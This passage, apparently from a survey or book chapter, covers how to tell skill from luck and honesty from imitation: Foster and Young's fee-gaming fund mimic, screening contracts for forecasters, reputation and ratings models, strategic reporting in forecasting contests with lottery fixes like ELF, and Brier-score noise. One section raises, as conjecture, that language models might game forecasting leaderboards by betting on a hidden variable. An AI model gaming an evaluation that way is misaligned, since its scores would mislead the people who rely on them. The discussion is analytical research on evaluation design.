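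At fair odds, a contract that costs 1/11 of a dollar and pays $1 pays out one time in 11. Foster and Young show that the real probability is no higher than this if stocks grow faster than bonds on average, so the manager survives the year with probability at least 10/11, or 1/1.1. To copy a series of returns that exceed the benchmark by factors $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$, he repeats the trick each year. His probability of completing the series is at least

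$$\frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

An unskilled manager can copy a skilled manager's record of 10% a year over ten years with probability $1.1^{-10}$, or about 38.6%. He needs to know how large her returns are, but not how she earns them.

By the same formula, if all unskilled managers play this strategy, a clean record multiplies the odds that its owner is skilled by at most the compounded excess return, which is 2.6 in this example. If one manager in ten is skilled, a clean record of ten years at 10% above the benchmark raises the chance that a manager is skilled from 10% to only about 22%, and ten years at 2% above it raises the chance to 12%.

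To calculate the fees, Foster and Young assume that bonds return 5%, so the skilled manager's fund grows by 15.5% a year before fees. Two and twenty then comes to about 4.4% of the fund's value at the start of each year. They estimate that over ten years the skilled manager would collect more than $80 million in fees and the mimic could expect more than $40 million. These totals are slightly too high because Foster and Young apply the 4.4% to the fund's value at the end of each year. The correct totals are about $74 million and $42 million. The mimic's investors can expect their money to grow by about 1% a year after fees, compared with 5% in bonds.

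The mimic earns less only because his fund is smaller on average. Per dollar of expected returns, his expected fees are at least as high as the skilled manager's, and Foster and Young prove this for any contract without penalties. He also attracts new money as fast as she does until his fund crashes, because investors see the same record.

Most people would hesitate to accept a 61% chance of ruin. Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic could start several funds, ostensibly under separate management, and have each take an independent gamble. His total earnings would then be close to their expected value. They add that it makes no difference to investors whether he is a fraud or sincerely thinks he can outsmart the market. (How often real managers owe their records to plain luck is a statistical question for a later section.)

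There is some evidence that real funds take this kind of risk. Foster and Young cite a finding by Agarwal and Naik that many equity funds have payoffs like those of someone who has sold insurance against a stock market fall. They note that this does not prove the managers do it consciously. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a later paper, also describes strategies with very rare, large losses as a good way to disguise luck as skill.

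### Four ways to repair the contract

Many contracts already include a *high-water mark*, under which the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This limits the pay of a manager whose fund falls and recovers. But the mimic's fund rises every year until it loses everything, so he never has to earn back a loss.

Investors could also hold back the bonus until the end of the ten years. If the mimic's fund survives, it will have grown to $352 million after the 2% annual fee, and his bonus will be $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus, but he receives it only if the fund survives, so its expected value is about $17 million. He also expects about $24 million in annual fees, which brings his expected total to about $41 million, hardly less than with yearly bonuses. Postponement costs him little because the fund's faster growth while it survives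 makes up for the risk that it won't.

A third proposal is to make the manager put his own money into the fund. Suppose he has to own 10% of it, or $10 million. Leaving aside the return on bonds, his stake grows to $25.9 million with probability 38.6% and otherwise falls to zero. Its average value is still $10 million, so the requirement doesn't deter a manager who cares only about the average. Foster and Young point out that a manager could also cancel the risk by making the opposite bet privately. A manager with most of his wealth in a single fund would presumably be more careful, unless he could hedge or spread his money across several such funds.

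Penalties for poor performance look more promising, because the mimic expects to crash more often than not. Let $X$ be the fund's compounded excess return over its life and $\phi$ the fee for achieving it. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible penalty, which the manager must deposit in advance so that investors can collect it. We can again leave out bond returns.

A skilled manager who turns down the contract can invest $\delta$ herself and gain $\delta(X-1)$. She accepts only if the fee is higher than this:

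$$\phi > \delta(X-1)$$

The mimic earns the fee with probability $1/X$ and loses his deposit otherwise. He accepts if

$$\frac{\phi}{X} > \delta\left(1-\frac{1}{X}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $X$ gives the skilled manager's condition, so a penalty that keeps out a mimic who cares only about his average earnings also keeps out the skilled manager.

For example, suppose the deposit is $20 million and the target is again 10% a year for ten years. The skilled manager would gain $31.9 million by investing the $20 million herself, so she won't accept a lower fee. At that fee, the mimic has a 38.6% chance of earning $31.9 million and a 61.4% chance of losing $20 million. His expected gain and expected loss are both $12.3 million, so he breaks even. Any higher fee would attract them both.

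This argument depends on the skilled manager being able to earn the same return by investing her deposit in her own strategy. If the strategy had already reached the largest size at which it works, the deposit would cost her less. She might then accept a fee that the mimic would refuse, and a penalty could separate them.

### What investors need to see

Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers must distinguish themselves in some way other than their returns, such as by disclosing their strategies and the risks their investors bear. Otherwise large numbers of mimics could enter the market, and investors who lost confidence might withdraw from both good and bad funds.

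The journal version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), makes the stronger claim that no compensation scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. It adds clawbacks, which let investors recover bonuses already paid, to the remedies that fail unless investors can also see positions and strategies. It also contrasts compensation schemes with performance measures, some of which managers cannot manipulate. The two claims are compatible. A measure that averaged over everything that might have happened to the mimic's fund, and counted total loss as catastrophic, would rate him very badly, but investors who look at one surviving fund see only what did happen.

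Investors who can see a manager's positions can spot a mimic's options before they cost anyone money. An auditor who found 110 million contracts against a fall in the index would know where the 10% came from. Investors could also prohibit such trades. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* models managers who work to improve their private information about prices. In that model, trading restrictions are essential because a manager could otherwise undo the incentives in his fee. But investors may not understand the positions they see. Foster and Young acknowledge that a manager can disguise the strategy, and they credit Andrew Lo with showing how to conceal a similar one by building the options out of other trades.

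### Contracts that an ignorant forecaster would refuse

The case for contracts is somewhat better when Alice is hiring a forecaster. Instead of testing Bob, she can offer him a contract with a payment and a possible fine, and hope he turns it down if he knows nothing.

If Alice knows that the true probability is never in the middle, she can offer Bob a contract that he will accept if he is an expert and refuse if he is a charlatan. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is either 25% or 75%, and an expert knows which. Alice pays Bob $35 to name the less likely outcome and fines him $100 if it occurs. An expert pays the fine a quarter of the time, so he expects to gain $10. A charlatan who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely expects to lose $15, so he refuses. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) attributes the general result to Babaioff and colleagues.

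In practice, even an expert may be unsure of the probabilities when she signs. If she still thinks the two cases are equally likely, she faces the same bet as the charlatan, so he will accept any contract that she would. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if experts cannot learn anything after signing, every charlatan will accept any contract that all experts would accept.

They then let experts, but not charlatans, gather information before answering. Suppose an expert can carry out a study that identifies the right case three times in four. If she always names the outcome that the study makes less likely, it occurs with probability

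$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{8}$$

Alice now offers $95 with a fine of $200. A charlatan who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely expects to lose $5, so he declines. Unlike the charlatan, an expert with the same belief can learn more by paying for a study. She expects to gain $20 before paying for it, so she accepts if the study costs less than $20.

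The contract deters only charlatans who recognize their own ignorance. One who wrongly believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects to pay the fine 30% of the time and gain $35, so he accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that Alice cannot fix this with better terms. Any contract that experts would accept would also attract charlatans with certain beliefs, because a charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold, before or after her study.

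Alice must also know roughly how much the study costs and how much it helps. No single contract would work for every possible cost. Whitmeyer and Zhang also assume that an expert who refuses the contract earns nothing. Foster and Young's penalties, by contrast, fail because a skilled manager can use her skill elsewhere. A forecaster who could trade on her study would likewise demand better terms from Alice, and those terms might attract the charlatan.

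Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, use a second forecaster instead. Each forecaster's pay depends on how much lower his Brier score is than his rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose Alice pays Bob $1,000 times the difference plus $20, and the chance of rain is again uncertain, this time between 30% and 70%. If Bob knows the true chance, he expects at least $20 whatever his rival does. If Bob doesn't know it, his safest forecast is 50%. He could then expect to lose as much as $40 to a rival who does know it, or $20 after the bonus.

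The bonus must be less than $40 to deter ignorant forecasters. Barreras and Riascos's proof sets it at $80, which an ignorant forecaster would gladly accept, but their argument holds with a smaller bonus. They also assume that an ignorant forecaster judges a contract by its worst case and believes that his rival may be informed. If two ignorant forecasters agreed to say 50% every day, each would collect the bonus every time. A forecaster who is certain of a false probability would also accept, so Tetlock's overconfident pundits might have signed either contract.

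### Ninety-nine clean deals

Unlike the impostors discussed so far, who lack the ability they claim to have, a dishonest trading partner can behave well, and usually does as long as doing so is profitable. Economists first developed the theory of this kind of imitation for a firm that wants to look tough rather than honest.

Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that faces a potential rival in each of many towns, one after another. If a rival enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the last town, the store has no later rival to frighten, so it shares. Rivals know this, so a price war in the town before would frighten nobody either. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the store never fights and every rival enters. Selten called this a paradox because it seems obvious that a few early fights should discourage later rivals.

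Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolve the chain-store paradox by making rivals slightly unsure of the store's motives. Suppose the rivals think there is a one-in-ten chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store, which does not enjoy them, will still fight early on, because sharing a market once would reveal that and invite the other rivals in. In the paper's example, a rival stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. An ordinary store is then sure to fight any rival until only four towns remain, whether it started with ten towns or a thousand.

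Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find the same pattern when the doubt is instead about whether the firm follows a fixed rule. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, the threat of a price war still deters rivals, but the probability of one goes to zero. A reputation can therefore be effective even if no one has tested it.

The same logic applies to honesty. Suppose a seller makes 100 deals, each with a new buyer who can see how the earlier deals went. Delivering the goods earns him 1, and keeping the money without delivering earns him 2. Nobody buys from a seller who has cheated before. One seller in ten is honest and always delivers, and the rest are opportunists.

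In the first case, only the seller knows that deal 100 is his last. On deal 99, an opportunist can cheat and earn 2, or deliver and then cheat on deal 100, which earns him 3 in all. He would lose even more by cheating earlier. Both kinds of seller therefore deliver 99 times in a row, and the record doesn't help tell them apart. The chance that the seller is honest is still 10%, and so is the chance that he will deliver on deal 100. A buyer who treated the deals like coin tosses, using the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$, would put the chance of delivery at 99%.

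Buyers can protect themselves a little if they know when the seller will stop selling. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from an honest deal and loses 1 if the seller cheats her. She then buys only if the chance of delivery is at least 50%. Adapting Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium to this case gives the following figures for a seller who has not yet cheated.

| Deal | Chance that the seller is honest | Chance that he delivers |
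|---|---|---|
| 1 to 96 | 10% | 100% |
| 97 | 10% | 80% |
| 98 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 99 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |

Some opportunists cheat on deals 97 to 99, so each delivery in those deals raises the probability that the seller is honest. From deal 98, buyers are indifferent between buying and refusing, and they buy only half the time. If one refuses, trade ends. After 99 clean deals, the probability that the seller is honest has risen from 10% to 50%, entirely because of the last three. The first 96 are no evidence of honesty, and 996 wouldn't be either, because opportunists also deliver on all the early deals.

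An opportunist may also cheat before the end of the relationship if an order is large enough. In the case where buyers do not know when the seller will stop, he can still expect to earn 51 after deal 50: 49 from honest deliveries and 2 from cheating at the end. If deal 50 is so large that cheating on it would bring him more than 51 extra, he will cheat then. A record of small deals is therefore weak evidence about a large one. Milgrom and Roberts similarly find that a firm will pay more for a reputation when it expects to use it more often.

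### A platform that earns a commission

The opportunist waits until deal 100 because cheating even once would end his business. If only one complaint in ten became public, he would cheat on each of the last seven deals. So his conduct depends on whoever publishes the complaints, often a marketplace that takes a share of every sale.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, ask how accurate such a platform would want its reputation scores to be. In their model, the platform labels each seller good or bad. A good seller delivers, and he and the buyer each gain $r$, which is less than 1. A bad seller keeps the money, gaining 1 while the buyer loses 1. Sellers pay a commission $c$ on each sale and gradually copy whichever kind of seller earns more. The platform gives the "good" label to a share $\alpha$ of good sellers and, by mistake or on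 purpose, to a share $\beta$ of bad ones.

Bad sellers never disappear. If nearly all sellers were good, buyers would ignore the labels, and cheating would pay better than delivering. As bad sellers multiply, buyers start to insist on a good label, which favours the good sellers again. The market settles where the share of good sellers is

$$\frac{1-\beta}{r(1-\alpha)+(1-\beta)}$$

At this point, buyers always buy from sellers with a good label and buy half the time from the others. With $r = 0.85$, $c = 0.45$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the model gives these results:

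| Bad sellers who get a good label | Good sellers in the market | Sales per 100 visits | Buyer's average gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 91.6 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 88% | 91.9 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 82% | 92.4 | 0.53 |

When the platform gives 60% of bad sellers a good label instead of 20%, its revenue rises by less than 1%, while buyers lose more than a fifth of their gains. If it gives more than about 65% of bad sellers a good label, they earn more than good sellers even when buyers follow the labels, so good sellers die out and buyers leave.

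The platform has an incentive to mislabel bad sellers only if it also fails to recognise some good ones. If it could recognise every good seller for free, it would earn the same at any $\beta$ below the limit, so it would lose no profit by labelling every seller correctly. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin think it more realistic that accuracy is expensive. In their numerical examples, the platform can label 60% of good sellers and 40% of bad ones "good" at no cost, and over a wide range of conditions it makes the most profit by paying to raise both percentages. They describe this as paying to make good and bad sellers harder to distinguish, which is only partly right because the platform also gets better at recognising good sellers.

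The model simplifies the market in ways that matter for reputation. Labels do not build up over time, buyers do not return to the same seller, and sellers cannot post fake reviews. The model also has only one platform, so it leaves out competitors that might attract buyers with more accurate scores. It therefore shows that a platform can profit from inflated ratings even when no seller manipulates them, but not how much of the inflation on real platforms has this cause.

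The incentive often reverses if the platform can set its own commission. It then tends to charge a high one, typically more than 80% of what a good seller gains from a sale in the paper's examples. Good sellers have thinner margins than bad ones and survive only if the labels strongly favour them, so the platform often invests in labelling fewer bad sellers as good. Buyers get more accurate scores, which sellers fund through the commission.

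## Contests that reward only the top of the ranking

A forecasting contest can attract distorted forecasts even if its organiser wants only accurate ones, because of how it awards the prize. The usual contest scores every forecast with a proper scoring rule, adds up the scores and rewards whoever comes first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster". Netflix offered $1 million for the best predictions of film ratings, and recruiters hire the winners of machine-learning contests on Kaggle. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

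Under a proper scoring rule, contestants get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. But a contestant who wants the prize only has to beat everyone else, by any margin.

Suppose Carol thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and knows that Bob will say 90%. If she says 80%, she beats him only if it stays dry, so her chance of winning is 20%. If she says 95%, she beats him whenever it rains, so her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier penalty also rises, from 0.16 to 0.18.

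Bob can exaggerate too. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed two forecasters who anticipate each other's reports and each want both a good score and a bonus for beating the other. In Witkowski and colleagues' summary of the result, forecasters who care about rank typically state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Exaggeration can help a forecaster who knows less than a rival. Suppose the chance of rain is either 30% or 70%, and only Carol knows which. If both forecasters are honest, Bob says 50% and Carol wins 70% of the time. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) finds the equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Carol rounds her forecast to 0% or 100%, and Bob tosses a coin to choose between the same two numbers. Carol then wins only 60% of the time,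 and neither forecaster gives the organiser a realistic probability.

### Contestants who played to win

Some contest winners have said they took their competitors' likely forecasts into account. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who estimated his chance of winning by dividing the probability that his predictions were accurate by the number of competitors with similar predictions. An unpopular forecast could therefore be worth making even if it was less likely to be right.

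These are two winners' own accounts, so they do not show how common the practice is. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much the practice could help. In a five-question tournament against 30 others, a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly.

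Distorted forecasts can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But they add that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat the simple average in practice, and that these methods can take advantage of honest reports.

### Do more questions restore honesty?

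Monroe and colleagues prove that strategic reporting can still help in a contest with many questions, because a contestant who is far ahead has a reason to make her forecasts *less* extreme. They compare her to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead, while the team that is behind takes long shots. Forecasters have long assumed that strategic reporting stops helping once a contest has enough questions, and in Sempere and Lawsen's simulations the gain from distorting a single forecast was indeed much smaller after about ten questions.

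Suppose the chance of each event is either 10% or 90%. Carol knows which, and Bob always says 50%, so his penalty is always 0.25. If Carol is honest, her penalty is 0.01 when the likelier outcome occurs and 0.81 when it doesn't. She loses to Bob if the less likely outcome occurs in more than 30% of the events. If she says 30% when the chance is 10% and 70% when it is 90%, her penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, and she loses only if the less likely outcome occurs in more than 40% of the events. Over ten events, with ties split evenly, changing her forecasts this way raises her chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%.

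Monroe and colleagues show that when there are at least 32 such events and rivals stay close to 50%, this hedged report never does worse than a nearly honest one and sometimes does better. So no equilibrium is close to honest, however many events there are. Still, Carol has little to gain from hedging in a long contest, because with 32 events she would beat Bob more than 99.9% of the time by being honest.

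They also find conditions under which two contestants will be roughly honest. Both must think they have a chance of winning, and both must be unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about the outcomes. These conditions are more likely to hold in a fairly short contest, because over many events the better forecaster builds a lead that the other has no realistic chance of overcoming.

### Why the winner must be drawn by lot

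Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking the winner must involve chance to be *strictly truthful*. Under a strictly truthful rule, a forecaster always has a better chance of winning if she states her true beliefs than if she states anything else.

With a single event and Bob's forecast fixed, any report by Carol wins always, never, only if it rains, or only if it stays dry. Since she can state infinitely many probabilities, some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. For example, 80% and 70% both beat Bob's 90% only if it stays dry, so if Carol believes 80%, she loses nothing by saying 70%. With $m$ yes-or-no events, there are $2^m$ possible results and $2^{2^m}$ sets of results in which a report might win. This number is still finite, so the same argument applies.

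The theorem allows for such contests that don't reward lying. If the organiser gave the prize to the first contestant in alphabetical order, nobody would gain by either lying or being honest. To reward honesty strictly, the organiser has to let small changes in a forecast make small changes in the probability of winning.

Giving each contestant a chance of winning proportional to her score also fails to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the score is one minus the Brier penalty, and Carol believes an event has a 50% chance while Bob reports 100%. Carol wins with probability 0.71 if she reports 50% and 0.74 if she reports 80%. This happens because the organiser divides her score by the total of both scores, which depends on the outcome, so one outcome counts for more than the other.

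The *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism* (ELF), by Witkowski and colleagues, avoids this by subtracting the rivals' scores instead of dividing by the total. It works as follows for one event.

1. Each of the $n$ contestants starts with a chance of $1/n$.
2. After the event, the organiser gives each forecast $y_i$ a score between 0 and 1, such as $R(y_i,x) = 1-(y_i-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
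3. The organiser raises or lowers each contestant's chance according to how her score compares with $A_i$, the average score of the others:

$$f_i = \frac{1 + R(y_i,x) - A_i}{n}$$

4. These chances add up to 1, and the organiser draws the winner accordingly.

Carol's forecast affects only her own score in this formula, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score. If she believes 80% and Bob says 90%, her chance of winning with a forecast of $y$ is

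$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[(0.9-0.8)^2 - (y-0.8)^2\right]$$

| Carol's forecast | Chance of winning the usual contest | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

### What honesty costs

The drawback is that a worse forecaster often wins. If the true chance of rain is 80%, Carol's forecast is exactly right, but Bob wins 49.5% of the time. In a larger contest with $n$ contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants would win at most 2% of the time.

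Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters and one event, ELF gives the better forecaster at least as high a chance of winning as any strictly truthful contest that treats contestants alike, responds smoothly to their forecasts and always favours the more accurate one. The usual contest does worse in this example even if both forecasters are honest, because Bob would win whenever it rained, which is 80% of the time.

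Over many events, though, the usual contest would find the better forecaster if everyone were honest, while ELF would still cap each contestant's chance of winning at $2/n$. Witkowski and colleagues propose I-ELF, a second version for independent events. The organiser runs a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random. The scores must stay slightly below 1 for honest reporting to be strictly the best strategy. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1.

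Under I-ELF, the better forecaster's chance of winning can approach 1 very slowly as events are added. Suppose every event has an 80% chance, and Carol always says 80% while Bob always says 90%. After 100 events, Carol has about a 54% chance of winning under I-ELF, compared with about 90% in the usual contest if both were honest. I-ELF removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it needs about 27,000 events to raise her chance to 95%, while the usual contest needs fewer than 200.

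*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) accepts slightly dishonest forecasts in exchange for a faster result. It draws a single winner, with the following chance for a contestant whose total score is $S_i$:

$$\frac{e^{\eta S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta S_j}}$$

If $\eta$ is small, changing one forecast changes this chance almost in proportion to its effect on the score, so contestants give forecasts close to their true beliefs. If $\eta$ is large, the highest score nearly always wins, and contestants again have an incentive to exaggerate. With a suitable $\eta$, the number of events needed to pick a nearly best forecaster grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. Up to a constant factor, this is as few as the usual contest needs when contestants are honest.

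*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit bound for nearly independent events. With 100 contestants, about 387,000 events are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. This is not a minimum, so real contests may need far fewer.

A lottery also doesn't help much if contestants care more about being ranked first than about the prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can choose which results to publicise, and they suggest keeping the winners anonymous. Anonymity would not suit a developer who enters a model to advertise it.

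### Betting on one hidden variable

The guarantees for I-ELF assume that events are independent, but real events often share a cause. A contestant can then improve her chance of winning by guessing the cause and adjusting all her forecasts to fit.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. Nobody knows which it is, so before the first toss, the honest forecast of heads for each toss is 50%. One contestant always says 50%, a second always says 67% and a third always says 33%. The logarithmic score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and higher is better.

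| Forecast for every toss | Expected score per toss if the coin favours heads | If it favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| 50% heads | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% heads | −0.87 | −0.64 |

Before anyone knows which way the coin is biased, the honest forecaster has the best expected score. But whichever way it is biased, one of the other two has a better expected score than he does. Over 100 tosses, he wins only about 4% of the time. More tosses lower his chances further, because they reveal the bias more clearly and one of the other two has guessed it.

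Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if all the events are copies of one another, because the copies provide no more information than a single event. ELF remains strictly truthful when events are correlated, but I-ELF may not. Frongillo and colleagues study events that are only partly dependent, such as local elections, which depend strongly on other races in the same state and weakly on races elsewhere. If each event depends strongly on at most $b$ events, counting itself, and only slightly on the rest, the exponential lottery still works, but their bound on the number of events it needs grows with $b^2$. In the coin example, every toss depends on the same hidden bias, so the guarantee doesn't help in practice.

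The same problem could affect rankings of language models on forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model with information only up to September 2024 that has to forecast political and economic events in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election in November. An honest model would average its forecasts for each possible winner. A model that assumed one candidate would win would do very badly if wrong, but if right it would probably rank above the honest one.

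Some contest winners have described forecasting strategically, which is direct evidence that people do it. The concern that language models do it too is still conjecture. Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether current models bet on hidden variables in this way, and noted that the models' forecasts were not very consistent with one another. But the ranking can mislead even without strategic forecasting. If developers submit many models with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events may come first, and its score will then overstate its ability.

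Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models on several separate periods. Each period needs its own questions and its own forecast date, so that the result of the 2024 election is unknown in only one of the tests. A model that bets on a 50-50 outcome in each of three periods would then have a one-in-eight chance of being right in all three. Using separate periods works less well for events like the COVID-19 pandemic, which affect nearly every question for years.

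### Flaws in forecasting platforms

Even a platform that offers no prize can reward dishonest forecasts if its scoring rule has a flaw. Sempere and Lawsen found such a flaw in the rule used by two public sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. Forecasters could update their forecasts while a question was open, and the sites averaged each forecaster's Brier penalty over that time. If the event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the days up to then.

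Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leader will resign in exactly two weeks and no chance that he will resign later in the year. If he resigns, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If he doesn't, it counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who states $p$ for those two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of

$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9\times\frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

This is lowest at $p \approx 0.74$, so someone who believes the probability is 10% should report 74%. Sempere and Lawsen observed that forecasts on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started out too high, which is consistent with this incentive. They doubted that forecasters were inflating them deliberately.

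The remedy is to give each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early. Metaculus, another forecasting site, already did this in 2021. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the problem and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. It had also raised the issue during the original tournament, which a US intelligence research agency ran, but other participants voted against changing the rule. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell still had the flaw when Sempere and Lawsen wrote, though the platforms may have changed their rules since.

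Forecasters can also gain by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected penalty is above 0.16. Organisers could prevent this by requiring an answer to every question, or by assigning the community's median forecast to anyone who doesn't answer.

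Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the first round attracted very few forecasts, so the organisers began requiring each participant to publish at least three comments. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he commented less, especially in tournaments with prizes, because he had realised he was better off not sharing. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast. The organiser could not fix the total prize money in advance, because forecasters dividing a fixed sum according to their scores would again have no reason to help one another.

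## Luck and stable ability in short track records

Even when every contestant forecasts honestly, the winner of a contest may have won by luck. The effect of luck shrinks only slowly as a record grows, and people often rely on short records, such as one season of forecasts or five years of returns. How much a record shows about ability depends on its length, how much the agents differ in ability, how many others had a chance to be lucky, and whether the results are independent of one another.

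### How luck hides a small error

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, splits a forecaster's Brier penalty into an unavoidable part, a part due to error and a part due to luck. Let $p$ be the true probability of an event and $q$ the forecast, and let $X$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because $X^2 = X$, the penalty $(q-X)^2$ equals $q^2 + (1-2q)X$. Writing $X$ as $p + (X-p)$ and rearranging gives

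$$(q-X)^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 + (1-2q)(X-p)$$

The expected penalty, $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, is the one that makes the Brier score proper. Luck adds $(1-2q)(X-p)$, which averages zero.

Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening and Bob is always 10 points off, so he says either 40% or 60%. A perfect forecaster says 50% and gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Bob gets 0.16 when the outcome he thought more likely happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, which averages 0.26. His error adds 0.01 to his average penalty, while luck moves his penalty on each question up or down by 0.1.

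Over $N$ questions, the average penalty for Bob's error stays at 0.01, but the standard deviation of his average luck shrinks to $0.1/\sqrt{N}$. After 100 questions, this standard deviation is also 0.01, so Bob beats the perfect forecaster whenever his luck is more than one standard deviation better than average, which happens about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, his luck has to be more than two standard deviations better than average, and his chance falls to about 2%.

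Small errors are hard to detect because, as an error shrinks, the penalty it adds shrinks with its square, while the effect of luck shrinks only in proportion to it. If Bob were 5 points off, his error would add 0.0025 to his penalty per question, and luck would move the penalty by 0.05. He would still have a 16% chance of winning after 400 questions and a 2% chance after 1,600.

Errors about unlikely events take fewer questions to detect. The difference between Bob's penalty and the perfect forecaster's has a standard deviation of $2|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per question. If the true chance $p$ is 10% and Bob's forecast $q$ is 20%, his error still adds 0.01 to his average penalty, but the standard deviation is only 0.06. His chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions drops to about 5%.

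### Comparing two forecasters

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so in practice Alice can only compare Bob with other forecasters. MacKay gives a bound that requires no true probabilities. If two forecasters' probabilities differ by $\delta$ (the root-mean-square difference over all questions), the luck in the gap between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most

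$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If scores typically differ by 0.1 per question, the standard error of the average difference over 100 questions is 0.01. A gap of more than 0.02 would then be hard to explain by luck.

MacKay applied this to the forecasting tournament his mathematics department at York held for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, which he won by 0.002. His rule of thumb is that the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin exceeds 0.02, so he concluded he had probably been lucky. He estimated that the rankings of the top 15 to 20 contestants were accurate only to within three to five places. The runner-up, his head of department, had copied the bookmakers' odds.

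The bound also shows why forecasters should answer the same questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve language models on 334 questions from Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 had an average Brier score of 0.135 and its GPT-4.1 had 0.154, with standard errors of about 0.010 and 0.014. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the gap would be little more than one standard error. But both models answered the same questions, so a surprising outcome tended to worsen both scores. The gap of 0.019 would be more than three standard deviations if their forecasts typically differed by 0.1, but less than two if they differed by 0.2.

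A gap that would be convincing if it appeared may not appear. If Carol's true advantage over Bob is 0.02 and the luck has a standard deviation of 0.01, her measured lead will exceed 0.02 only half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over the prices in a prediction market. They consider events with even odds and forecasts that differ from the market by 15 points, and they allow a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions needed to detect an advantage of $a$ is then

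$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{a}\right)^2 \times 0.15^2 \approx \frac{0.139}{a^2}$$

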